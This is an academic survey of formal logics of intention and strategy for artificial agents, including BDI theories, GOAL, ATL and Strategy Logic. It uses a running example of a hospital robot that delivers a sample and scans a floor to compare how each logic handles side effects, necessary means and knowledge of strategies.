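The possible-worlds rule closes intentions under logical consequence, as it does beliefs. An agent therefore intends everything logically equivalent to what it intends, as well as every logical truth. A robot that intends to do both jobs also intends that one and one make two. It also intends to deliver the sample or make noise, a condition that noise alone would satisfy.

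Khaitovich and Özgün consider these results worse for intention than for belief. One can defend logical omniscience as an idealisation, because a perfect reasoner would believe everything that follows from its beliefs. But even a perfect reasoner who goes to the dentist wouldn't intend the pain it foresees.

The same rule also yields a principle that many authors want. If p is true at every intention-accessible world, and q is too, then so is p ∧ q. This is agglomeration:

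I p ∧ I q → I(p ∧ q)

The robot needs something like agglomeration. If it considers the two jobs separately, it will find nothing wrong with the ramp. It has to consider d ∧ s to discover that it needs the lift. Agglomeration also exposes conflicts between intentions. If the robot intended d, s and ¬n separately, as Semmling and Wansing's system allows, agglomeration would require it to intend d ∧ s ∧ ¬n as well, which it knows to be impossible. One of the principle's critics objects that it pushes agents towards "one enormous compound intention". Khaitovich and Özgün mention this objection but keep the principle.

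In Cohen and Levesque's theory, realism makes an agent prefer the effects it believes its chosen actions will have. If the robot believes that doing both jobs will involve noise, there is noise in every chosen world where it does both. Persistence is supposed to stop this preference from becoming an intention. If the dental patient later hears of an anaesthetic and no longer believes that the filling will hurt, the patient can drop the preference for pain without believing that the pain has occurred or that it never will, so pain was not a persistent goal.

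Rao and Georgeff object that this does not help an agent that never changes its mind about the effect. The robot is such an agent, since it keeps preferring future noise until it knows it has made some. The reasoning that makes INTEND d true therefore also makes INTEND n true. Creel and colleagues admit that even in their revision of the theory, agents avoid intending side effects only "for the wrong reasons".

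Rao and Georgeff block closure under believed effects by using the extra trees that their sub-world condition allows. To stop the robot from intending the noise, we can add copies of its goal tree and intention tree in which the lift is silent. The robot still does both jobs in every intention-accessible tree, so INTEND(A F(d ∧ s)) remains true. But n never becomes true in the silent intention tree, so INTEND(A F n) is false. The robot still believes that the noise is unavoidable and can plan around it, just as Rao and Georgeff's patient can decide to bring a strong painkiller to the dentist's.

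Unfortunately, one can remove the means in the same way. If one adds another pair of trees, in which the ramp takes only 1 unit and the robot uses it, the robot does not intend to ride the lift, although it believes it cannot do both jobs without it. The sub-world condition allows an agent to leave out of its intentions anything it merely believes to be necessary, whether a side effect or a means.

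Closure under logical consequence also remains. As a partial remedy, Rao and Georgeff mention "minimal models", which logicians now usually call neighbourhood models.

### Listing what the agent intends

In a neighbourhood model, each world comes with a list of the propositions that the agent intends there, where a proposition is a set of worlds. Cao (2025), in *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents*, uses such lists for preference and intention in BPICTL, an extension of a branching-time logic. The truth condition is:

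I φ is true at w if and only if the set of worlds where φ is true is on the agent's list at w.

The list may contain the set for d ∧ s without the larger set for d ∨ n, so closure under logical consequence fails. It may contain two sets without their overlap, so agglomeration fails. Logically equivalent sentences still stand for the same set, so an agent that intends one intends the other. Cao includes an agglomeration axiom for preference but not for intention.

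BPICTL also has an axiom about believed equivalence:

(B(φ ↔ ψ) ∧ I φ) → I ψ

This turns out to be far too strong. Another of Cao's axioms requires an agent to believe that whatever it intends is false now and can become true. At the start the robot believes that d is false. It therefore believes that d is equivalent to a contradiction, since both are false. By the axiom above it intends the contradiction, so it must believe that a contradiction can come true, which the logic rules out. The same argument works for any other intention, so no agent in BPICTL can intend anything. (In the simple example model that Cao gives, the list of intentions is in fact empty.)

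One could avoid this by requiring the agent to believe that φ and ψ will always be equivalent, not just that they are equivalent now. But r and n are always equivalent, so a robot that intends to ride the lift would still have to intend the noise.

The programming language GOAL represents an agent's beliefs and goals as sets of sentences instead of sets of worlds. In the version that de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues present in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, an agent's state consists of a set of beliefs Σ and a set of goals Γ. The agent believes φ if φ follows logically from Σ, and has φ as a goal if φ is in Γ. Each goal must be consistent and must not follow from the agent's beliefs. If a sentence follows logically from a goal and meets these two conditions, it must be in Γ too.

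If the robot has the goal d ∧ s, it therefore also has the goals d, s and d ∨ n. It does not have the goal n, because d ∧ s implies n only together with a belief. This solves the side-effect problem for noise, but r isn't a goal either, for the same reason, so closure under necessary means fails again.

If a programmer enters d and s as separate goals, the robot does not have the goal d ∧ s, since neither goal entails it. De Boer and colleagues reject agglomeration because an agent can have the goals of being at home and being at the movies without wanting to be in both places at once. They even allow an agent to have both p and ¬p as goals. Singh's *Intentions* deals with such cases by adding time to the principle:

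I p ∧ I q → I(F p ∧ F q)

An agent that intends p and intends q thus intends to achieve each at some time, in either order or together, so the moviegoer can see the film and then go home. This timed version of agglomeration seems better than giving up the principle altogether. The robot's jobs stay done once finished, so on any path where F d and F s hold, d and s are eventually true together. The robot can therefore infer from the timed version that it needs the lift.

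### Separating sentences that are true together

Khaitovich and Özgün's logic has a hyperintensional operator for intention, which means the operator can treat two sentences differently even if they are true at exactly the same worlds. The logic builds on an idea from the philosophers Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein that an intention is a solution to a decision problem, a question about what to do. If someone can get to the station by bus, by tram or on foot, each of these is a complete solution, and "bus or tram" is a partial one.

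Beddor and Goldstein represent a decision problem by dividing the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete solution. An agent can intend φ only if the problem covers what φ is about. This requirement blocks some unwanted consequences, but r and n divide the worlds in the same way, so a problem that covers one covers the other.

Khaitovich and Özgün illustrate the difficulty with a ticket clerk. A customer asks for a ticket for train (2;13). The clerk knows that this train leaves platform 2 at 13:00, but intends only to hand over the ticket with the right number. The platform and time are not part of the clerk's problem, even though they identify the same train.

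They therefore treat decision problems as basic objects and not as divisions of worlds. For each basic sentence, the model specifies which problems it helps to solve. One problem can be part of another, and whatever helps to solve the part helps to solve the whole. I φ is true at w if and only if both of these hold:

- φ is true at every world where the agent fulfils the intentions it has at w.
- φ is a partial solution to the decision problem that the agent is solving at w.

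Their rules for compound sentences imply that φ is a partial solution only if every basic sentence in it is one.

Suppose the robot's problem covers the delivery, the scan and the route, but not noise. The robot then intends d, s and r and, by agglomeration, which holds in this logic, all three together. Although n is true at all the same worlds, it is not a partial solution, so the robot does not intend it. Nor does it intend d ∨ n, because that also mentions noise. Intention is not even closed under logical equivalence, since every agent intends the trivial truth ⊤, which contains no basic sentences, but the robot intends d ∨ ¬d only because its problem covers delivery.

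An agent does intend a necessary consequence of its intentions if that consequence is a partial solution to its problem. This restriction also applies to necessary means. The robot intends to ride the lift only because the example included the route in its problem. If the robot had not yet considered the route, it could intend to do both jobs without intending to ride the lift, even if it knew the lift was the only way to do them.

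| Closure principle | Rao and Georgeff | GOAL | Neighbourhood lists | Hyperintensional logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | yes | yes, unless already believed | no | only within the problem |
| Logical equivalence | yes | yes | yes | only within the problem |
| Believed effects | no | no | no | only within the problem |
| Necessary means | no | no | no | only within the problem |
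| Agglomeration | yes | no | no | yes |

(The column for neighbourhood lists leaves out Cao's additional axioms. In the last column, the agent must know the connection for certain.)

It is less clear why noise should be outside the robot's problem. Lack of control explains the dental and tax examples, since the patient cannot remove the remaining risk and the citizen cannot choose how the monarch spends the money. But the robot can avoid noise by taking the ramp and leaving the floor unscanned, just as the dental patient can avoid pain by staying at home. Khaitovich and Özgün leave a formal account of control to later work, and for now the robot does not intend the noise because the modeller left noise out of its problem.

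This matters when an agent has thought about a side effect. Suppose the robot weighs the noise against the scan and then decides to take the lift. If its problem now covers noise, the logic implies that it intends the noise. That seems wrong, because Strategic Bomber doesn't come to intend the children's deaths just by thinking about them. *Contrastive Intentions* treats intention as a relation between an agent, an action and an alternative. One could then say that the robot intends to make noise rather than leave the floor unscanned, without saying that it simply intends to make noise.

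### Holding an agent responsible for every consequence

Singh agrees that people's intentions are not closed under logical consequence, but argues that a designer may accept closure for an artificial agent. The designer can require the agent to have worked out its priorities and decided rationally what to do, and can then hold it responsible for whatever it does. An outside observer cannot tell from an agent's possible actions whether it is trying to achieve p or a logical consequence of p, because the consequence is true whenever p is. Logics without closure also easily become intractable.

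Singh's own theory derives intentions from strategies and holds that an agent intends everything that must happen if it carries out its strategy successfully. Someone loading a photocopier has to pick up a ream of paper, but does not intend to pick up the particular ream they pick up, since another would have worked. A robot whose strategy is only to deliver the sample does not intend to make noise, because it could take the ramp, but a robot whose strategy is to do both jobs does. Singh avoids closure under believed effects because the definition of intention does not involve beliefs, so the robot doing both jobs intends the noise whether or not it expects any.

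Closure also causes problems for designers. Singh cites Allen Newell, who regarded it as a profound limitation of describing agents by their knowledge and goals, since such descriptions may fail to cover whole ranges of behaviour. Robert Boyer argued that the only safe course is to check whether each result relies improperly on closure, which means examining the proofs as well as the theorems. Singh accepts that closure remains a shortcoming in a theory meant to clarify what intentions are.

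Responsibility does not seem a good reason to call the noise intended. A hospital that wants to hold someone responsible for it needs only the formula A G((d ∧ s) → n), which doesn't involve intention. Calling the noise intended would also wrongly lead the staff to expect the robot to look for another way to make noise if the lift ran silently. Singh elsewhere distinguishes what an agent intends from what it brings about intentionally without having intended it, and the noise fits the second description better. Singh notes that such results can still be evidence of an agent's priorities. For example, a robot that rides a noisy lift so that it can also scan the floor evidently gives the scan priority over quiet.

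## How do a strategy and an objective determine each other?

Singh defines an agent's intentions in terms of its strategy, so he holds that a robot doing both jobs intends the noise. Logicians who study games usually work in the opposite direction, starting from an objective and determining whether an agent has any strategy that would bring it about. Their logics define ability and need additions to describe what an agent intends.

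### Singh's language of strategies

Singh defines strategies in *Technical Framework* and uses them to define intention in *Intentions*, the next chapter of the same 1994 book. A strategy here is a designer's description of how an agent behaves, and it can be quite coarse. The agent need not store the strategy as a plan, and the strategy may simply describe how the agent's hardware works.

The basic strategy is do(q), which means achieving the condition q by any actions that work. An objective q is therefore a simple strategy, do(q). For example, we can't plan every step of a robot's walk down a hall, because people and furniture may move, but we can still describe the robot as trying to reach the front door. Larger strategies combine simpler ones, as programs do. The table shows which periods of time count as performing each form of strategy, where q is a condition and Y, Y₁ and Y₂ are strategies.

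| Strategy | A performance of it |
|---|---|
| skip | is a single moment |
| do(q) | ends at the first moment when q is true |
| Y₁; Y₂ | is a performance of Y₁ followed by one of Y₂ |
| if q then Y₁ else Y₂ | is a performance of Y₁ if q is true at the start, and of Y₂ otherwise |
| while q do Y | repeats Y a finite number of times, possibly zero, until q is false |

The strategy do(d); do(s) can succeed even when the robot scans the floor before delivering the sample, because do(q) takes no time if q is already true. If the robot scans first and then takes the lift, do(d) ends when it arrives, and do(s) is complete at the same moment. The strategies do(d); do(s), do(s); do(d) and do(d ∧ s) therefore succeed on the same paths. They differ in which part comes first, and this affects the choice of next action. A designer who wants the delivery to come first could write do(d ∧ ¬s); do(s).

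With these periods one can state exactly Singh's definition, that an agent intends whatever must happen if its strategy succeeds. Let ⟨Y⟩ mean that a performance of Y begins now. Then I p is true at a moment if and only if the agent's strategy at that moment is some Y for which this holds:

A(⟨Y⟩ → F p)

The conditions d, s and n occur on every path where do(d); do(s) succeeds, so the robot intends all three.

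This definition lets a designer work out an agent's intentions from a description of its behaviour. Singh can also attribute intentions to a system that nobody would describe as having goals, since the system still follows some strategy.

But the formula is too broad, because F p is true if p occurs anywhere on the path, even now or long after the strategy has succeeded. Under this formula, the robot intends to have 3 units of battery because it has them at the start, and it intends the sun to rise tomorrow if that is certain to happen.

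Strategies that cannot succeed cause a different problem. If the robot's strategy is do(d ∧ s ∧ ¬n), the robot does not perform it on any path, so the formula is trivially true for every p and the robot intends everything, including contradictions. Singh can exclude this case by requiring that an agent's strategy succeed on at least one path. The same requirement excludes "while true do Y", because an endless loop never counts as performed, so a guard robot that patrols forever would need a different kind of description.

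### Does the robot escape the side-effect problem?

*Intentions* nevertheless includes the claim that the theory avoids the side-effect problem, on the grounds that the following is possible:

I p ∧ B A G(p → q) ∧ ¬I q

Suppose a robot has the strategy do(d) and intends to deliver the sample. It wrongly believes that the ramp squeaks, and so believes that every delivery involves noise. Because the ramp is actually silent, the strategy succeeds on some path without noise, so the robot does not intend the noise.

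The combination above is possible only if the agent's belief is false, as the robot's is in the example. If q really is true whenever p is, then q occurs on every successful path on which p occurs, so an agent that intends p also intends q. Although intentions are not closed under beliefs, the robot with the strategy do(d); do(s) therefore intends the noise, because the noise really is unavoidable.

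Singh's result does not help with the examples that made side effects a problem, since Strategic Bomber and the dental patient correctly predict what will happen. Under Singh's definition, if every way of carrying out the bomber's strategy destroys the school, he intends to destroy it. The definition does handle necessary means correctly, at least when the agent knows what they are. It implies that the robot intends to ride the lift, which Rao and Georgeff's theory does not guarantee.

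### What a group can ensure

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a language for stating what agents can bring about when others may interfere. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) defines it over "concurrent game structures", which consist of states and the moves open to each player in each state. All players move at once, and their moves together determine the next state.

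A strategy in ATL is a rule that gives a player's move after every possible sequence of states. It leaves nothing open, whereas do(d); do(s) covers many such rules, including "lift, then scan", "scan, then lift" and versions of both that begin with some waiting. For a group C of players, the main formula is:

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ φ is true at a state if and only if the members of C can each choose a strategy so that φ holds on every path that can result from these strategies.

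⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that the group C can ensure φ whatever the other players do. If C contains all the players, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ means the same as E, "on some path", because together they can pick any path. If C is empty, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ means the same as A, "on all paths".

When the robot acts alone, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ is equivalent to E, so the example needs a second agent. Suppose at each step, while the robot chooses its action, a nurse either holds the lift or leaves it free. If the nurse is holding the lift when the robot tries to ride it, the robot stays where it is and uses no battery.

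| Formula at the start | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| E F(d ∧ s) | true | The nurse may leave the lift free |
| ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F(d ∧ s) | false | The nurse may hold the lift for ever |
| ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F d | true | The robot can take the ramp |
| ⟨⟨robot, nurse⟩⟩ F(d ∧ s) | true | They can cooperate |
| ⟨⟨nurse⟩⟩ F d | false | The robot may wait for ever |
| ⟨⟨nurse⟩⟩ G ¬(d ∧ s) | true | The nurse can hold the lift for ever |

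The first two rows differ in value because E F(d ∧ s) requires only that some possible future reaches a state where d and s both hold. Alur and colleagues make a similar point with a train and a gate controller. Branching-time logic can express that the train may stay outside the gate forever, but not who decides whether it does. ATL can express that the controller can keep out a train that lacks permission to enter, and that the controller cannot force any train to enter.

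If one player cannot ensure a result, it does not follow that the others can prevent it. In another of their examples, two players each choose one of two moves at the same time, and p becomes true if the choices match. Player 1 cannot ensure p, but player 2 cannot ensure ¬p either. If the players take turns instead, one side always has a winning strategy.

### Ability is not intention

At the start, the robot can ensure that it delivers the sample, and it can also ensure that it never does:

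⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F d ∧ ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ G ¬d

An agent can have both abilities, but it would be incoherent if it intended both results. The robot can even put off the delivery for ever while remaining able to make it, written ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ G(¬d ∧ ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F d). This formula describes the idle robot that Cohen and Levesque's theory excluded.

An agent can also intend what it cannot ensure. A robot that sets out to do both jobs, hoping the nurse will leave the lift free, intends to do them even though ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F(d ∧ s) is false. Singh criticises Werner for requiring that an agent be able to achieve whatever it intends.

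ATL can still help an agent that has already chosen its objective, because checking an ability formula involves computing a winning strategy. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) applies this in practice.

A logic can bring ability closer to intention by counting only strategies that the agent might actually follow. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) does this for BDI programs, whose actions come from a library of stored plans. Each plan has the form φ[α]ψ, meaning that α is a reasonable action for achieving ψ when the agent believes φ. A strategy counts only if every action it prescribes comes from one of the agent's plans, fits the agent's beliefs and serves one of its current goals.

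Suppose there is no nurse and the robot's library contains plans for the ramp and the scan but none for the lift. The robot is physically able to do both jobs, but if it followed its plans it would run out of power before finishing them. Yadav and Sardina's logic can express this difference, so a designer can check whether a program's plans are sufficient for a task that its hardware allows. However, their formula is still about what the agent can ensure, and the agent may have several acceptable strategies to choose from.

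### Reasoning as if an agent followed a strategy

*Intentions and Strategies in Game-Like Scenarios* (Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2005) adds intended actions to ATL. For each agent and state, the model lists the actions the agent may intend to do there, and agents do only what they intend. If the list contains several actions, either the agent picks among them at random or the modeller does not know which it will do.

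They also add an operator for reasoning about a strategy that an agent may not have. Let σ be the name of a strategy:

(str_a σ) φ is true if and only if φ would be true if agent a's intended actions were those of σ.

The formula is true if φ holds in the model where the actions in σ replace a's list of intended actions. If σ is "take the lift, then scan, then wait" and the nurse is left out, then (str_robot σ) A F(d ∧ s) is true, whatever the robot intended before. Supposing σ₁ and then σ₂ has the same effect as supposing σ₂ alone. The later supposition can replace the earlier one because the operator never removes a physically possible action. In a related logic of commitment, unintended actions disappear from the model, so the agent cannot change its mind.

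Jamroga and colleagues use these tools to define goals. An agent has φ as a goal if both of the following hold:

- φ is certain if the agent does only what it intends, whatever the other agents do.
- φ is not certain if every agent, including this one, may do anything physically possible.

The second condition excludes the battery level and the sunrise, which Singh's definition wrongly counts as goals. The noise is still a goal of the robot that follows σ, because the robot could have avoided it by waiting. Jamroga and colleagues concede that their definition does not fully deal with unwelcome consequences of an intended course of action.

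The definition also gives odd results for inactive agents. In the main example, three agents operate a rocket that carries cargo between London and Paris, and only agent 3 can refuel it. The rocket is in London with an empty tank. If agent 3 intends to do nothing, the rocket will certainly stay in London, so by this definition agent 3 has the goal that it stay there. Similarly, a robot that intends only to wait has the goal of never delivering the sample, even if it has no objective about the sample.

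Singh's definition works better when the nurse is brought back. The robot tries the lift and means to scan afterwards, but the nurse may hold the lift forever. Under Jamroga and colleagues' definition, doing both jobs is then not a goal, because the robot's intended actions do not guarantee it. Singh considers only the paths on which the strategy succeeds, so the robot intends to do both jobs even though it may fail, as is true of most intentions. A definition that combined Singh's restriction to successful paths with the condition that p not be certain anyway would avoid both problems, though it would still count the noise as intended.

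### Strategy Logic

An ATL formula can express that somebody has a strategy, but it contains no symbol for the strategy. ATL with intentions has names for particular strategies, but it cannot express that some strategy or every strategy has a property. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced Strategy Logic to express such claims about games where two players take turns. *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) extended it to games where any number of players move at the same time.

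Their logic separates choosing a strategy from using it. One part of a formula introduces strategies with "there is a strategy x" (∃x) or "for every strategy y" (∀y). Another part assigns them to agents, so that (robot, x) means that the robot follows x. For example, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F d becomes:

∃x ∀y (robot, x)(nurse, y) F d

The benefit comes from using x more than once. A hospital might want a robot that delivers the sample whatever the nurse does and that also scans the floor if the nurse cooperates:

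∃x [∀y (robot, x)(nurse, y) F d ∧ ∃z (robot, x)(nurse, z) F(d ∧ s)]

One such strategy is for the robot to try the lift once, scan if the ride succeeds, and take the ramp if it fails. The ATL formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F d ∧ ⟨⟨robot, nurse⟩⟩ F(d ∧ s) is weaker, since it can be true even if the robot needs a different strategy for each conjunct. The example also shows why strategies may need memory. A failed attempt leaves the robot in its starting state, so if its choice depended only on the current state, it would try the lift again after every failure.

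In Strategy Logic, two agents can also share a strategy, or one agent can change its strategy halfway while the others keep theirs. The order of the quantifiers matters because in "∃x ∀y" the same robot strategy has to work against every strategy of the nurse's, while in "∀y ∃x" the robot may choose its strategy after learning the nurse's.

This expressive power makes formulas very hard to check. For ATL, the time needed grows in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula. For Strategy Logic, the time is still polynomial in the size of the model, but each further alternation between "there is" and "for every" in the formula can add another exponential, so no fixed number of exponentials bounds the time for all formulas. Mogavero and colleagues also identify a fragment, limited to one temporal objective at a time, that is no harder to check than ATL*, an extension of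 ATL. The hospital's formula falls outside that fragment because it combines two objectives.

Enqvist and Goranko (2021), in *The temporal logic of goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games*, take a middle course. Their formulas do not name strategies, but one formula can assign a different objective to each group. It is true if a single set of strategies, one for each agent, lets every group secure its own objective even if everybody outside the group deviates. Their example is a puzzle in which sheep and wolves want to cross a river in a small boat, and the wolves eat the sheep on any bank where the wolves outnumber them. An ATL formula can express that the animals can cross safely if they all cooperate, but the plan might depend on wolves who could break the agreement halfway. Enqvist and Goranko's formula adds that the sheep's part of the plan must keep them safe whatever the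 wolves do.

### Having a strategy and knowing it

So far we have assumed that the robot knows everything relevant. Now leave out the nurse and suppose that the lift has two buttons. One leads to the ward and the other to the basement and back, and either ride costs 1 unit. To do both jobs, the robot has to press the correct button first, because a wasted ride leaves 2 units, enough for the delivery or the scan but not both. The left button is in fact the one that leads to the ward.

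| What the robot knows about the lift | Has a winning strategy | Knows that one exists | Knows which it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which button is correct, but not whether the lift works (it does) | yes | no | no |
| That it works, but not which button is correct | yes | yes | no |
| Both | yes | yes | yes |

Let W mean that the robot does both jobs if it follows strategy x, and let K mean "the robot knows that". In the second row, K ∃x W is true but ∃x K W is false, so the robot has what philosophers call *de dicto* knowledge of a strategy but not *de re* knowledge. If it only had to deliver the sample, it would have both, because pressing the left button and then, if necessary, the right one works in either case.

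*Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (Belardinelli, 2014) illustrates the distinction with a game. Player A secretly chooses 0 or 1, and then player B chooses 0 or 1. A wins if the numbers match; otherwise B wins. After A's choice, B knows that some move would win but not which one. Belardinelli therefore holds that K_B ∃y (B wins) is true and ∃y K_B (B wins) is false.

His definitions do not quite give this result. They let a strategy depend on the whole state of the game, including A's secret choice, so "choose the opposite of A's number" is a strategy for B. It wins in both situations that B cannot tell apart, so the second formula is true. The order of the quantifiers is not enough, and the definitions must also exclude strategies that B could not carry out. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) describes the same fault in the original epistemic version of ATL, which simply added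 knowledge to the existing definition of a strategy.

The usual remedy is to require strategies to be uniform. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) defines a uniform strategy as one that selects the same action in any two states the agent cannot tell apart. *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) discusses a version of Strategy Logic in which each quantified strategy comes with a description of what its user can observe.

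A uniform strategy can win without the agent knowing that it will. For example, "press the left button, then scan" is uniform and happens to win, but the robot does not know this. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* (2020) calls such a strategy objectively winning. A subjectively winning strategy must also succeed from every starting point that the agent considers possible or, for a team, that any member considers possible.

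Some logicians build this requirement into the definition of ability. In *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019), a group has the power to achieve something only if it has a strategy, knows that it has one and knows what it is. For example, an intelligence report about the Germans lets the British know that they have a strategy to save a convoy, but they don't know what the strategy is, so they lack the power to save the convoy. This definition seems right for an agent that must decide what to do. A designer choosing a program for the robot can use the weaker notion, because they may know which button is correct.

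Limited information also makes abilities harder to check. Alur and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide every ATL formula when players have only partial information about the state. Researchers often avoid this difficulty by considering only strategies without memory. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) describes uniform, memoryless strategies as standard and directly relevant to verification programs such as MCMAS. Restricting attention to memoryless strategies rules out the robot's strategy of trying the lift once, unless the modeller makes the failed attempt part of the state.

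### When others know the strategy

Knowing an agent's strategy can also be useful to other agents. Most logics assume either that no agent knows another's strategy or that every agent knows everyone's. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) allows for cases in between. Its models include a list of who knows whose strategy. The entry "ba" means that b knows a's strategy, and "aba" means that a knows that b knows this.

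They apply this to the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which players see one another's cards but not their own and must play them in ascending order. In a simplified version, b has a 1 and c has a 2, and the players move in the order a, b, c. Player a could tell b about the 1, but a better move is to tell c about the 2. Suppose a's strategy is to give c this hint if b has a 1, and otherwise to tell b that b has no 1. If b knows this strategy, b can infer from the hint to c that b has a 1. Then b plays the 1 and c plays the 2, so one hint leads to two good plays.

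If b does not know a's strategy, b cannot learn about the 1 from the hint to c. Player a must also know that b knows the strategy, since otherwise a cannot count on b to draw the right conclusion.

Sometimes no finite number of levels of knowledge is enough. Suppose two agents must agree on a number, and both know that one of them started with 0 and the other with 1. The first agent picks the smaller number but does not announce this. The agents count as agreeing only if the choice of 0 is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that the choice is common knowledge if and only if the first agent's strategy is common knowledge. They also show that an algorithm can check formulas in these models if the formulas don't mention common knowledge. It is an open question whether an algorithm exists for formulas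 that do.

Their account of ignorance is less convincing. An agent that does not know another agent's strategy considers it possible that it does know that strategy. Negative introspection therefore fails, so agent b can fail to know that agent a will do something without knowing that it fails to know this. Negative introspection holds again if all strategies are common knowledge. A player who has never learned another player's strategy would normally be aware of this, although people can overlook gaps in their knowledge.

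In these models an agent knows either another agent's whole strategy or none of it. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) also covers partial knowledge. It represents an agent's partial plan as a class of complete strategies, any of which may be guiding the agent. It represents a second agent's information about the plan as another class, which contains the first if the information is correct. Suppose the nurse knows that the robot always takes the ramp when it has only a sample to deliver. If the nurse sees the robot take the lift, the nurse can infer that it also means to scan the floor. But if the nurse's information allows for strategies that use the lift for a delivery alone, the nurse cannot tell from the lift ride whether the robot also means to scan the floor.

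## When does a current strategy license an action?

A strategy licenses an action if it permits the agent to perform that action now. The robot's strategy do(d); do(s), to deliver the sample and then ensure that the floor gets scanned, does not specify which action the robot takes next. Logicians define "permits" differently, and their conditions give different results even for a robot with four actions.

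Adding a porter to the example shows the differences. The porter cannot interfere with the robot's first step, but at any later step can lock the lift for the rest of the day, even in the same step that the robot tries to ride it. If the robot tries a locked lift, it stays where it is and uses no battery. The porter cannot affect the ramp or the scan.

In the table below, Y is the agent's strategy and do(q) is the part it is currently carrying out. At the start, this part is do(d). HAPPENS a means the agent performs or attempts action a next.

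| Condition for licensing a | Formula |
|---|---|
| The current part can still succeed | E(HAPPENS a ∧ F q) |
| The whole strategy can still succeed | E(HAPPENS a ∧ ⟨Y⟩) |
| The agent can force success, beginning with a | ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩(HAPPENS a ∧ ⟨Y⟩) |
| A stored plan calls for a | Some plan φ[a]ψ has B φ true, and ψ entails a goal not yet achieved |
| The agent intends a | INTEND(A HAPPENS a) |

Singh discusses the condition on the current part and uses a version of the forcing condition. The condition on the whole strategy applies to single actions his requirement that a strategy succeed on at least one path. The last two conditions depend on what the robot has stored or intends, but the first three depend only on its strategy and its surroundings:

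| First action | Battery left | Delivery still possible | Both jobs still possible | Both jobs guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Ramp | 1 | yes | no | no |
| Scan | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Wait | 3 | yes | yes | no |

All four actions leave the delivery possible. Taking the lift or the ramp completes it, and after a scan or a wait the robot can still use the lift if the porter leaves it open. Considering the whole strategy rules out the ramp, since the one remaining unit is not enough for a scan. Only taking the lift now guarantees both jobs, because nobody can stop the robot from scanning once it has delivered the sample. If it scans or waits first, it can finish both jobs only by riding the lift, which the porter may lock.

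The condition on the current part is too weak for an agent with more than one thing to do. It licenses taking the ramp, which the robot knows will ruin the rest of its strategy. The forcing condition is too strong. If the robot wastes its first step by waiting, no action can still guarantee both jobs, so the condition licenses nothing.

### Waiting for ever

As long as the porter leaves the lift open, waiting leaves the robot in the same position. If waiting once is permissible because success remains possible, waiting again is permissible too, so the robot can wait forever without breaking either of the two conditions about possibility. The forcing condition prevents this at the start, but not once the robot has taken the lift. The robot then has 2 units left, and nobody can block its scan. Waiting one more step leaves the scan guaranteed, so the forcing condition licenses that wait and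 every later one.

Rao and Georgeff rule out such behaviour, which they call infinite deferral, with their axiom that an agent inevitably drops every intention at some time:

INTEND φ → A F ¬INTEND φ

Suppose the robot gives up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded. If it waited forever, it would keep the intention forever, which the axiom forbids. But no single wait violates the axiom, and the axiom gives the robot no reason to act now.

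Even a robot that procrastinates can satisfy the axiom. If it may also give up an intention that it no longer believes achievable, it can wait until the porter locks the lift and then drop the intention. The axiom is also too broad as written, because φ can be any formula. Under the possible-worlds rule, an agent always intends every logical truth, so it can never stop intending one, and the axiom contradicts the rest of the system. Rao and Georgeff suggest restricting φ to formulas about actions, to allow for goals of keeping something true. Even without such goals, φ must be restricted to exclude logical truths.

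Deadlines deal with waiting more directly. Let F≤k p mean that p becomes true within k steps. If the robot has to finish both jobs within four steps, an action a must satisfy

E(HAPPENS a ∧ F≤4 (d ∧ s))

with the number going down by one after each step. The jobs take two steps, so the robot may wait twice, and a third wait violates the condition. The same bound works with the forcing condition. A designer has to choose the number, and the robot may use up all the slack, but an observer can now point to the step at which it went wrong. With a plain "eventually" no finite record can show this, since a robot that has waited a million steps might still deliver the sample.

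### What an agent can do and what it will do

One could build a licence condition into the tree, so that the tree contains only licensed actions. Singh's *Intentions* considers this for the condition on the current part, calls it intuitively plausible, but rejects it. Suppose the robot's strategy is do(s). Riding the ramp would leave too little power for a scan, so the tree would leave out that action. Adopting the strategy would then make the robot unable to ride the ramp, even though its battery and the ramp were unchanged. More generally, an agent that intended a lasting condition would lose the ability to make that condition impossible. Singh thinks it reasonable to ask whether an agent with an intention will in fact do something else, but too strong to require that it cannot.

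He therefore leaves the tree alone and marks one path at each moment as the one that actually occurs. Let R φ mean that φ is true on that path. The constraint in *Combining Intentions and Know-How* is that if the agent's strategy selects at least one action, then R HAPPENS a is true for some selected action a. The strategy do(q), when q is still false, selects a if the agent knows two things:

- it can perform a now;
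- however a turns out, the agent will either have achieved q or know how to achieve it.

Singh compares this with Allen Newell's "principle of rationality", under which an agent selects an action that it knows will lead to one of its goals. Singh's constraint is stronger because the agent must be able to force the success of its strategy. It also deals with Buridan's donkey, which starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. If the donkey's strategy selects a step towards each bale, the donkey has to take one of those steps. But if the strategy selects nothing, the constraint does not apply, and the agent may do anything.

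Rao and Georgeff connect intention to action with another axiom:

INTEND(A HAPPENS a) → A HAPPENS a

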